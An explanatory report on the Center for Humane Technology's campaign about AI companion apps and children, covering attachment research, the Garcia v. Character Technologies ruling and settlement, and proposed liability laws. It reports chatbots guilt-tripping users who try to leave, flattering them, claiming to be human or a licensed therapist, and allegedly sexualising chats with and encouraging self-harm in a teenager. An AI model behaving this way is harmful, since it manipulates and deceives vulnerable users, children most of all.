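# The Center for Humane Technology's campaign on AI companions and harm to children

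## Why does the Center for Humane Technology say AI companions endanger children?

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is a US nonprofit that campaigns on how technology companies design their products. It first campaigned against social media platforms, which it said exploited human psychology to hold people's attention and sell advertising. Chatbots are now a large part of its work. Daniel Barcay is its executive director, and the campaign on AI companions is led by co-founder Tristan Harris and policy director Camille Carlton.

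An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, often through an invented character. Some apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this purpose. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more broadly, to include any AI system that gives someone companionship, whatever its designer intended. By that definition, ChatGPT is a companion when a teenager confides in it.

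CHT's main example is Character.AI. Carlton and the lawyer Meetali Jain explained how it worked in CHT's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), a podcast interview with Harris. Jain represents the mother of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Users could chat with a character that the company had made, or create one by supplying a name, a picture and some general instructions. All the replies came from one large language model that the company had trained. Jain said that she and her colleagues had tested characters explicitly instructed to avoid anything sexual, and that the chats still turned sexual within minutes. The app stores had rated the app as suitable from age 12 until shortly before the interview.

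CHT wants the law to treat AI companion apps as products. Product liability law holds manufacturers responsible for injuries their defective products cause, and liability depends heavily on what the manufacturer could have foreseen.

The Center for Humane Technology argues, roughly, that companies competing for users and for the lead in AI favour whatever keeps people chatting, including chatbots that seem human and agree with everything. It says people who chat for long enough grow attached, children most easily, so a company that offers such a product to children can foresee that some of them will be harmed. The evidence is good for some parts of this argument and thin for others, and most of it comes from adults.

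### From attention to attachment

CHT calls the business model of making money from users' emotional bonds with AI the "attachment economy", a term it shares with the researcher Zak Stein. CHT's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026) presents this model as the successor to the attention economy of social media, with the human capacity for bonding as the new commodity.

In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready*, Stein argues that interfering with attachment does deeper damage than interfering with attention, which is a matter of where people look. Attachment is the system through which infants bond with caregivers, and Stein holds that early attachments become the template for later relationships. He worries most about what he calls subclinical attachment disorders, in which people come to prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with friends,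 partners or parents, but have no condition that a clinician would diagnose.

Stein says AI companions differ from teddy bears because a teddy bear never talks back or adapts its personality to hold a child's interest. He adds that a healthy child asked to choose between the bear and its mother will pick the mother. He also suggests that spending hours trying to read the mind of something that has no mind can bring on psychosis-like states. None of the studies below tests this hypothesis.

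The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says David Sacks, while White House AI czar, called "AI psychosis" (delusions and breakdowns that people link to chatbot use) a "moral panic". CHT says the companies similarly describe these as edge cases that they can fix with some adjustments to the models. Stein replies that the cases in the headlines are the visible part of a problem affecting millions. He may be right, but the dozens of case histories he has analysed can't establish how common the problem is.

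### Competition and engagement

Harris attributes the first step to venture capital. He says a start-up that has raised $150 million at a billion-dollar valuation has to grow fast, so it will flatter users, sexualise conversations and do anything else that keeps them on the app. This is called engagement optimisation, which means designing or training a product to increase how long and how often people use it. Jain added that young users' private thoughts are scarce and valuable training data, which gives companies racing to build better models another reason to keep children talking.

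The incentive to keep users engaged is real. Knox and colleagues say the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement. The evidence about Character.AI is less direct. Carlton said the company intentionally used human-like design to keep users online longer, but she inferred this from the app's behaviour and from commercial logic. When Harris asked what data had been used to train the model, Jain answered that they didn't know.

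*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) offers better evidence, on what happens when a user tries to leave. (Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School is not the Daniel De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI.) The researchers ran 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. Each conversation had four exchanges and then a goodbye, and two coders judged whether the app's reply was an attempt to keep the user from leaving, for instance through guilt or the promise of a secret. On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz and 26.5% on Character.AI. It was zero on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation.

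The abstract calls these "real farewells", which is misleading because GPT-4o played the users. The apps' replies were real, though, and the replies are what matter here. The contrast with Flourish fits CHT's account of incentives, but Flourish is only one app, and an audit of replies can't show whether an app is deliberately trying to retain users or its model is imitating clingy characters in its training data.

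### Human-like design and constant agreement

Anthropomorphic design makes a chatbot seem human through features such as a claimed inner life, affection, or memory of the user. Carlton's examples from Character.AI include a bot that apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been having dinner, and messages begging the user never to leave.

Messages that beg users to stay do keep them chatting. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. After a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. All five manipulative replies kept people chatting more than the neutral one did, and the extra messages came from curiosity and anger rather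 than enjoyment. Because the replies were randomly assigned, this is causal evidence, but the effect was modest, at most an extra minute and a half on one occasion among adults. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, so manipulation may not benefit companies in the long run.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, thinks critics have made chatbots' constant agreement, or sycophancy, a scapegoat, but some of the evidence it cites supports CHT. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) calls the term too vague to regulate and cites research by the AI company Anthropic, in which only 9% of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. That chatbot, Claude, is a general assistant, so the figure is weak evidence about companion apps.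 ITIF also cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. ITIF treats this preference as a reason to leave the feature alone, but it also supports CHT's argument because it shows that agreement attracts users whether or not it serves them.

### Attachment, and whether it does harm

The best test of the link between design and attachment comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warmer, funnier, and more likely to simulate emotion and claim lived experience. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different versions, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

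The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended (6 points) and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future (also about 6). About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of dependency. They estimated one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and the warmest model put people off.

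The trial shows that human-like design causes attachment in adults, which is close to what Stein would predict. But the warm versions made no discernible difference after a month on standard questionnaires for depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, 0.04 for social health).

Two other studies found worse outcomes among heavy users, but neither can show that the chatbot caused them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial for MIT and OpenAI with 981 people, whose mean age was 39.9. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked longer, and the trial had no group without a chatbot. The researchers did randomly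 assign people to text or voice, and those results, if anything, point the other way. After adjusting for time spent, people given an expressive, emotionally engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people given plain text, although heavy use eroded the advantage.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intensive use had slightly lower wellbeing (indirect effects of 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale), and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link. The study measured that time only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so the data can't show which came first. Because 63% of participants dropped out and the effects were so small, I'd treat the study as a reason to run a larger one.

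There is also evidence that AI companions can help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) compared talking to a companion with doing nothing, watching videos or talking to a person, measuring loneliness before and after, and also followed users for a week. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), describes relief comparable to that from talking to a human stranger, and a survey in which 3% of Replika users credited the app with helping to prevent their suicide. It also describes a study in which daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly chosen peer. These findings can be consistent with the month-long trial, since Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved after conversations with warm models, though this effect faded over the weeks.

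ITIF objects to calling chatbot use an addiction. It argues that the term is medically inaccurate, that research shows no harm on the scale of tobacco or alcohol, and that chatbots differ from one another in a way that cigarettes don't. This is a fair objection to Harris, who spoke in 2024 of "addictive chambers" and hoped for a reckoning like that of big tobacco. It mostly doesn't apply to Stein, who also rejects the addiction model. He thinks helping someone out of an attachment to a chatbot is more like helping them leave an abusive relationship than like detox.

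### What is known about children

Carlton focuses on young people because their prefrontal cortex is still developing, and Stein does so because early attachments shape later ones. The trials by De Freitas, Kirk and Fang can't test either idea because their participants were adults.

Surveys at least show how many teenagers use chatbots. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so daily. It also found that 59% used ChatGPT and 9% used Character.AI, with Character.AI use twice as common in households earning under $75,000 (14%) as in richer ones (7%). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 54% had used chatbots for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support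 or advice.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's media use, reported much higher numbers. Knox and colleagues cite its estimate that 52% of US teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. Much of the gap probably comes from how companions are defined, since a broad definition includes ChatGPT whenever a teenager chats to it about their day. The Center for Humane Technology has called therapy and companionship the number one use of AI. Pew's figures show that this isn't true of American teenagers, although 12% of that age group is more than two million people.

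For the experiment in *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 US children aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two chatbot conversations about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot used warm, first-person language and promised always to be there, while in the other it was kind but said that AI has no feelings. The children rated the warm chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64), but not significantly more helpful. Among those who expressed a preference, 67% of the children and 53% of the parents chose the warm version.

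This is causal evidence that wording alone changes how close a child feels to a chatbot, but the children only read transcripts, and the researchers did not measure harm. Children who preferred the warm chatbot also had worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. CHT can cite this as proof that the product appeals most to vulnerable children, while ITIF can argue that lonely children need it most, since a companion is available when no friend or trusted adult is. Jain replied in 2024 that beneficial uses might exist, but that there was very little to suggest children were getting them. Only a long trial with minors could settle this, and it would be hard to run ethically.

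### Foreseeability

For the last step, Carlton relies on the history of Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She told Harris in the Center for Humane Technology interview that both had co-authored a research paper, while still at Google, on how people come to treat AI as human and the harms that can follow. She said they left because Google thought a public launch was too great a risk to its reputation. If her account is right, it is strong evidence that they could foresee users becoming attached.

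Knox and colleagues describe how AI companions might cause serious injury. They link 18 potentially harmful traits to possible causes, such as engagement optimisation, and to possible harms, including death. The traits include high attachment anxiety, as when a chatbot pleads with a user not to leave, and a tendency to make users feel protective of the chatbot. They call most of these links speculative and offer them as hypotheses to test.

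The null results from adults don't refute this argument, because a foreseeable harm can still be rare. A trial of 2,000 people from the general population would almost certainly miss an outcome that affects one user in 100,000, even though an app with millions of users would produce dozens of cases. The two sides disagree less about whether such cases exist than their language suggests. ITIF accepts that some children have killed or severely injured themselves, in part because of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

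## What did CHT do in Garcia v. Character Technologies, and what did the court decide?

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, and CHT advised her lawyers. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the case went to trial.

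### What Garcia alleged

The fullest official account of the case is the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in which Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. A judge deciding such a motion has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the account that follows is Garcia's, and no court has tested it.

Sewell talked mostly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, but also with others, including one that claimed to be a licensed therapist. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual, and one character asked him to stay faithful to it. Within a couple of months he was addicted. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took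 him to a therapist, who didn't know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media. In late February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and, shortly before he died, messaged the character, which asked him to "come home".

Garcia's lawyers came from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which Meetali Jain directs. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* dates the suit to October 23, 2024. CHT's page gives the date as November, perhaps because Conway ruled on an amended complaint that Garcia filed on November 9.

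Garcia sued Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google, and Google's parent company Alphabet, which she later dropped from the case. Her main claims were in product liability. She said the app had a design defect, meaning a flaw in every copy that made it unreasonably dangerous, and that the company had failed to warn users of dangers it knew about. Her other claims included negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

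Google didn't run the app, but Garcia argued that it was liable because Character.AI was really a Google project. Shazeer and De Freitas had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to found Character Technologies, and from 2023 Google supplied the computing power that the app ran on. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed the company's model and brought both founders back. Garcia argued that this arrangement let Google develop a risky product without risking its brand. Google answered that Character Technologies was an entirely separate company, and that Google had no control over the app and no role in Sewell's death, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025).

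### What CHT did

CHT advised Garcia's lawyers as an expert consultant. It was not a party to the case or her counsel. Her lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project announced the suit in *New Federal Lawsuit Reveals Character.AI Chatbot's Predatory, Deceptive Practices*, which credits CHT with "expert consultation" but doesn't describe the work.

CHT's own *Litigation Case Study* says the organization researched Character.AI's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots, then briefed and trained the legal team on how the technology worked. It says this research showed that Sewell's experience "wasn't a one-off". The case study gives no method or figures, so an outsider can't judge how strong that finding was.

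CHT says it also did publicity and policy work, including helping to shape the argument that the race to build more powerful AI had driven Character.AI's design decisions, and presenting the case to the European Commission and at a conference for state attorneys general. Some of the publicity is easy to verify. Jain discussed the case on CHT's podcast in 2024, and on the day of the ruling she and CHT's Camille Carlton issued a joint statement. CHT counts more than 150 media reports on the case by June 2025, but a mother suing Google over her son's death would have drawn reporters anyway, so the count doesn't show how much CHT contributed.

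The court record is almost no help in checking the rest. Conway's order doesn't mention CHT, and neither does the Tech Justice Law Project's own page on the case. This is normal for a consultant. In US federal courts, experts who will testify generally have to disclose their opinions, and the other side can question them under oath. Experts who only advise the lawyers usually don't, because the rules protect each side's private preparation for trial. Groups that want to address the judge openly can ask to file a brief. Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case* describes how three youth organisations did so in support of Garcia.

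CHT's influence on the case is hard to measure. Garcia's lawyers argued that human-like design was itself a defect, which is CHT's central complaint about AI companions, but they didn't need CHT to think of suing over design. The Social Media Victims Law Center was founded in 2021 to bring product liability claims against social media companies, and a California federal court had already accepted some claims of this kind in 2023. CHT's most likely contribution was technical knowledge of chatbots, but nobody outside the legal team can see that contribution.

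### Is a chatbot app a product?

The defendants argued that product liability law didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Florida's courts have never settled on a definition of "product" that covers software. Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products. Families who blamed a death on a video game or on *Dungeons & Dragons* have lost product liability claims for this reason. Courts have been more willing to apply product law to the workings of an app. In one Florida case, a man hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because his complaint was about its design, not any idea it expressed.

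Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint. Some of it concerned content, such as the sexual conversations and what characters said about suicide, and some concerned the app's design. Garcia alleged that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of these alleged defects. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

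Conway's ruling was narrower than many people have made it sound. It covered the app, under Florida law, for one group of claims, at a stage when she had to accept Garcia's factual allegations as true. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), written by Garcia's lawyers, lists among its takeaways that the language model behind Character.AI "is a product". The Center for Humane Technology and Jain were closer to the ruling when they said in the joint statement that AI systems "can, in fact, be considered products under the law".

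The distinction is easy to apply to an age check, which involves no message, but much harder to apply to anthropomorphic design. Garcia complained that characters said "uhm" and that many insisted they were real people. The company may have designed them to do that, but they did it in words, so the same sentence can be both evidence of a design defect and expression within the app. Conway didn't have to resolve this to let the case continue. A later court probably would have to, and CHT's case against AI companions depends heavily on the answer.

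### Is a chatbot's output speech?

All the defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred each of Garcia's claims. Their argument relied on the public's right to receive speech, so it didn't require a chatbot to have rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* quotes a company brief that describes this as a right to receive speech "regardless of its source". The company cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song, and told the court that "the medium makes no difference", as Courthouse News reported.

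Garcia replied that the company couldn't assert its users' rights, and that the chatbot's replies were "probabilistic computations" with no human speaker. She argued that even if they were speech, the Constitution wouldn't protect manipulative and obscene messages that pushed a child towards suicide. Law360 also reports her fallback argument that rules on age checks or filters for obscene material wouldn't restrict protected speech.

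Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. But the company still had to show that Character.AI's output was speech, and Conway found that it hadn't. Its lawyers had compared the app to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, without explaining which relevant features it shared with them. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway wanted a similar argument for Character.AI, and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

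Conway also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett suggested that an algorithm written to remove particular views carries out a human choice, which the First Amendment protects. She wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI to remove whatever is "hateful" and lets it work out what that means. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second example "at this stage of the litigation", and said she was "not prepared to hold" that its output was speech.

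Conway did not hold that the chatbot's outputs weren't speech. The Tech Justice Law Project reported that she had, both in its statement on the day of the ruling and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, which says she concluded that the outputs lacked the necessary human intent. Conway agreed with the defendants that the intent test Garcia relied on is for a different question, namely when conduct, such as burning a flag, counts as expression.

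The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech nonprofit, thought even the cautious version was wrong. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that arranging words into intelligible messages is the plainest example of speech. According to FIRE, the human choices that Conway couldn't find are made by both developers, who make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, and users, who shape the replies through what they write. FIRE added that courts protect the process of creating speech as well as the result, and that early rulings on new technology tend to last. It warned that if AI output had no protection, the government could control what chatbots are allowed to tell people.

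FIRE is persuasive on the general question. A law that banned chatbots from criticising the president would surely raise a First Amendment problem, even though a model chose the words. But that doesn't mean Garcia's suit had to fail. A company can produce protected speech and still be liable for giving children access to it without any checks, or for telling them they are talking to a licensed therapist. How much of her case would have survived depends on how much of it was really about design.

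The company and Google asked for permission to appeal immediately, and two industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), supported Google. Garcia said that the speech question might be important but that answering it would do little to advance the case (Mealey's, *Family*, 2025). Conway declined to consider any of the outside briefs on the request, including FIRE's (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025). In July she refused permission, reasoning that the case would continue even if the appeal succeeded and that the appeals court would have to examine disputed facts (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025). So no higher court has reviewed her earlier decision, and it doesn't bind other judges.

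### Which claims and defendants survived

Conway dismissed only one of the claims she examined.

| Claim | Result | Conway's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product liability (design defect) | Survived | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
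| Negligence through breaking a Florida law on simulated sex acts online | Survived | Neither side properly argued whether the chats counted |
| Deceptive trade practices | Survived | Characters allegedly insisted they were real, and Sewell allegedly believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | It was too early to say whether Sewell got fair value for his fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia or done in her presence |

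The negligence ruling matters most for CHT's wider argument because it depended on foreseeability. Conway relied on a general Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others has a duty of care, meaning that they must take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the risks, partly because Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a language model's text. Conway found no authority for Garcia's claim that the company's control over the app gave it a special duty to prevent suicide, like a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody.

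Conway kept Google in the case on two grounds. First, Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app, which could make Google liable as the maker of a defective part. Conway said that using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, wouldn't have been enough. Second, Garcia alleged that Google knew from internal research that the model was dangerous and still provided computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs, which could amount to aiding and abetting. These allegations still had to be proved with evidence.

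The ruling did less damage to the founders than CHT has suggested. Conway didn't rule that they could be personally liable for what their company did, which is what CHT implies when it says in its Center for Humane Technology case study that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil". The founders had argued that a Florida court had no power over them, and Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that question before they could raise it again. One founder did so in August 2025. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records that Garcia was still opposing him in December. The parties settled a month later.

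### The settlement, and what nobody had to prove

On January 7, 2026, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms weren't available. Nolan's (2026) *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* reports that the filings contain no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed the Florida case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. In late February the settlement was still pending, and an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of it.

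About a week after the filing, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center said in a joint statement that the families would continue their advocacy and that Character.AI had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers. Fifteen months earlier, the law center's head, Matthew Bergman, had accused the company of refusing to provide "even basic protections". By the time of the joint statement, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, so the praise had some basis. But friendly statements are also common in settlements, and they are little evidence of who would have won.

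The biggest question left open is whether defects in the app caused the death of Garcia's son, Sewell, as she would have had to prove to win at trial. The defence could have offered his diagnosis of anxiety and a mood disorder as another explanation. But he was diagnosed after months on the app, so Garcia could have argued that these conditions resulted from using it. A jury would have had to decide whether the chatbot's last messages encouraged him to die or continued a fantasy that the model could not understand, and whether he would have lived without those messages.

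Research on other users, such as the month-long trial in British adults, could have helped only a little, because an average across many people can't establish what happened to one boy.

Garcia would also have had trouble proving that the individual defects caused Sewell's death. Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, so an age check that enforced this rating would have let him in. The missing check mattered only if the company should also have kept out 14-year-olds or given them a different product. Garcia said that the company could have programmed the app not to abuse children and chose not to because it was desperate for users. Her claim is plausible, but her lawyers never had to show a jury what a safer version would have looked like or that it would have saved him.

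### The suits that followed

CHT says Garcia's case "paved the way" for others. The next came soon after, when two minors and their parents sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in Texas on December 9, 2024, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*. One of the cases that later settled concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limiting his screen time. The Texas suit came more than five months before Conway's ruling, and the Social Media Victims Law Center was among the firms involved, so the publicity and the lawyers probably did more than the precedent to bring it about. A Colorado suit, listed in Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, followed in September 2025, after the ruling.

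Families have also sued OpenAI. Nolan describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose family says ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". OpenAI has denied that its products were responsible for his death. Nolan also describes the case of a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas who died by suicide after the chatbot allegedly goaded him into ignoring his family. CHT's case study mentions a suit against OpenAI, but it describes consulting work only on Garcia's suit.

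In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more similar suits. He thought early wins might give plaintiffs "false hope", but also that the suits might overwhelm the AI industry.

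## What laws does CHT want, and what do critics say?

CHT wants Congress to pass a law that defines an AI system as a product and makes its developer liable for injuries, as a manufacturer would be. Garcia's lawyers had to argue both points in court. Two senators have introduced such a bill, but it has stalled. Measures aimed at minors have advanced further, and California has enacted one.

### CHT's liability framework

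CHT set out its proposal in 2024 in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. The proposal covers only what CHT calls "inherently dangerous" AI. That includes the most capable general-purpose models and any system used for certain high-stakes purposes, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, running critical infrastructure or influencing voters.

The list doesn't include AI companions. The framework would have covered Character.AI only if the company's model was powerful enough to qualify, and it's far from clear that it was. The framework mentions children once, in a sentence about social media.

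CHT separates developers, who build or substantially modify an AI system, from deployers, who use one or offer it to others. It would put most of the liability on developers because they understand the systems best and can prevent harm at the lowest cost to society. It says developers tell deployers too little about the risks, leaving deployers and consumers to bear the losses when something goes wrong. Its example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which a US court fined lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. That's a poor example, since lawyers are supposed to check their citations. The argument works better for a clinic that buys a chatbot and has no way to inspect the model. CHT would exempt small businesses that only deploy AI, but not small developers.

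Under the framework, a design is unreasonably unsafe if the likelihood and seriousness of the harm, judged at the time of release, outweigh the burden of a safer design and any loss of usefulness. Developers would also be liable for inadequate warnings. They would have to act on any danger they should have learned of after release, for instance with an update or a recall.

To prevent harm, the framework would also require companies to test their systems, reduce the risks they found and publish an "AI Data Sheet", modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals. The sheet would describe the training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of attempts to make the system misbehave. In return, courts would presume that a company that had done all this had acted reasonably, unless the person suing proved otherwise.

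CHT calls the framework "light-touch" in *Areas of Work* and in the title of an October 2025 article on product liability. The description is fair, but the presumption could be a serious obstacle for a bereaved parent, because a company with good paperwork would start the case with an advantage.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, parents whose children had died after using AI chatbots testified in the Senate. Later that month, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. CHT welcomed the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, which cites the parents' testimony. CHT said it looked forward to "working further" with the senators, so it had probably been in touch with them already, but the statement doesn't claim that CHT helped write the bill.

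The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, is much tougher on companies than CHT's framework. It defines an AI system so broadly that a satnav might qualify, and companion chatbots clearly would. It would impose strict liability for defective products, so a developer could be liable even if it had taken every possible care. It also drops the framework's presumption in favour of companies that follow the rules. A court could take compliance with safety regulations into account, but compliance wouldn't defeat a claim.

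However, the bill leaves out the testing requirements and the data sheet, so it keeps CHT's provisions for compensating people but little of what was meant to prevent injuries directly.

Several provisions would help families like Garcia's. "Harm" would include emotional distress as well as physical injury. If a company argued that a danger was too obvious to need a warning, courts would presume that it wasn't obvious to anyone under 18. Companies couldn't use their terms and conditions to waive users' rights. The law would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the injury came earlier, according to the sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

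A guest post on a defence lawyers' blog, Drug & Device Law (2025), calls the AI LEAD Act pro-plaintiff and says it would overturn the majority rule that electronic data isn't a product for purposes of strict liability. The bill would do nationally what Judge Conway did in May 2025 for one app in Florida. Its findings describe it as regulating products "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress can't decide by statute what the First Amendment protects, and a court could disagree. *AI Product Liability* (2026), by the corporate law firm K&L Gates, notes that plaintiffs increasingly focus their complaints on guardrails and default settings so that a case looks like a dispute about a defect rather than about content. They would still have to do that under the bill.

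The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, listed five sponsors and no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee on September 29, 2025. Durbin retires in January 2027, when this Congress ends and its unpassed bills lapse. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes a different Hawley–Durbin bill, which concerns platforms that facilitate child sexual abuse.

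CHT also says that Garcia's lawsuit prompted state bills. The timing fits, since *Legislators have filed AI ‘duty of care’ liability bills in 10 states* (2025) counted 11 bills by March 12, 2025, less than five months after she sued. The article discusses CHT's framework alongside the bills, which suggests that the framework was part of the debate. But the article is weak evidence that the lawsuit caused the bills, since interest in AI liability was growing anyway.

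### Rules for minors

Other measures regulate what chatbots may do with minors, or whether minors may use them at all.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 243 (California) | Requires crisis referrals for suicidal users; for minors, requires disclosure that the chatbot is AI, break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025 |
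| AB 1064 (California) | Would have barred companion chatbots for under-18s unless the company could ensure they wouldn't have harmful conversations | Newsom vetoed it |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification | Passed a Senate committee on April 30, 2026; not law |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (federal) | Would ban advertising on chatbots | Senator Ed Markey introduced it in March 2026; not law |

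ITIF calls AB 1064 a ban, while Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* mentions the bill's exception for chatbots that companies could make safe. The exception may make little difference in practice, because no developer can guarantee what a language model will say. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it could stop children from using AI at all.

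The GUARD Act, another Hawley bill, would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). Megan Garcia attended the committee vote, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. New York's legislature went further than the Senate in June 2026, when it passed a ban on companion chatbots for minors, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). ITIF still described the New York bill as a proposal in August.

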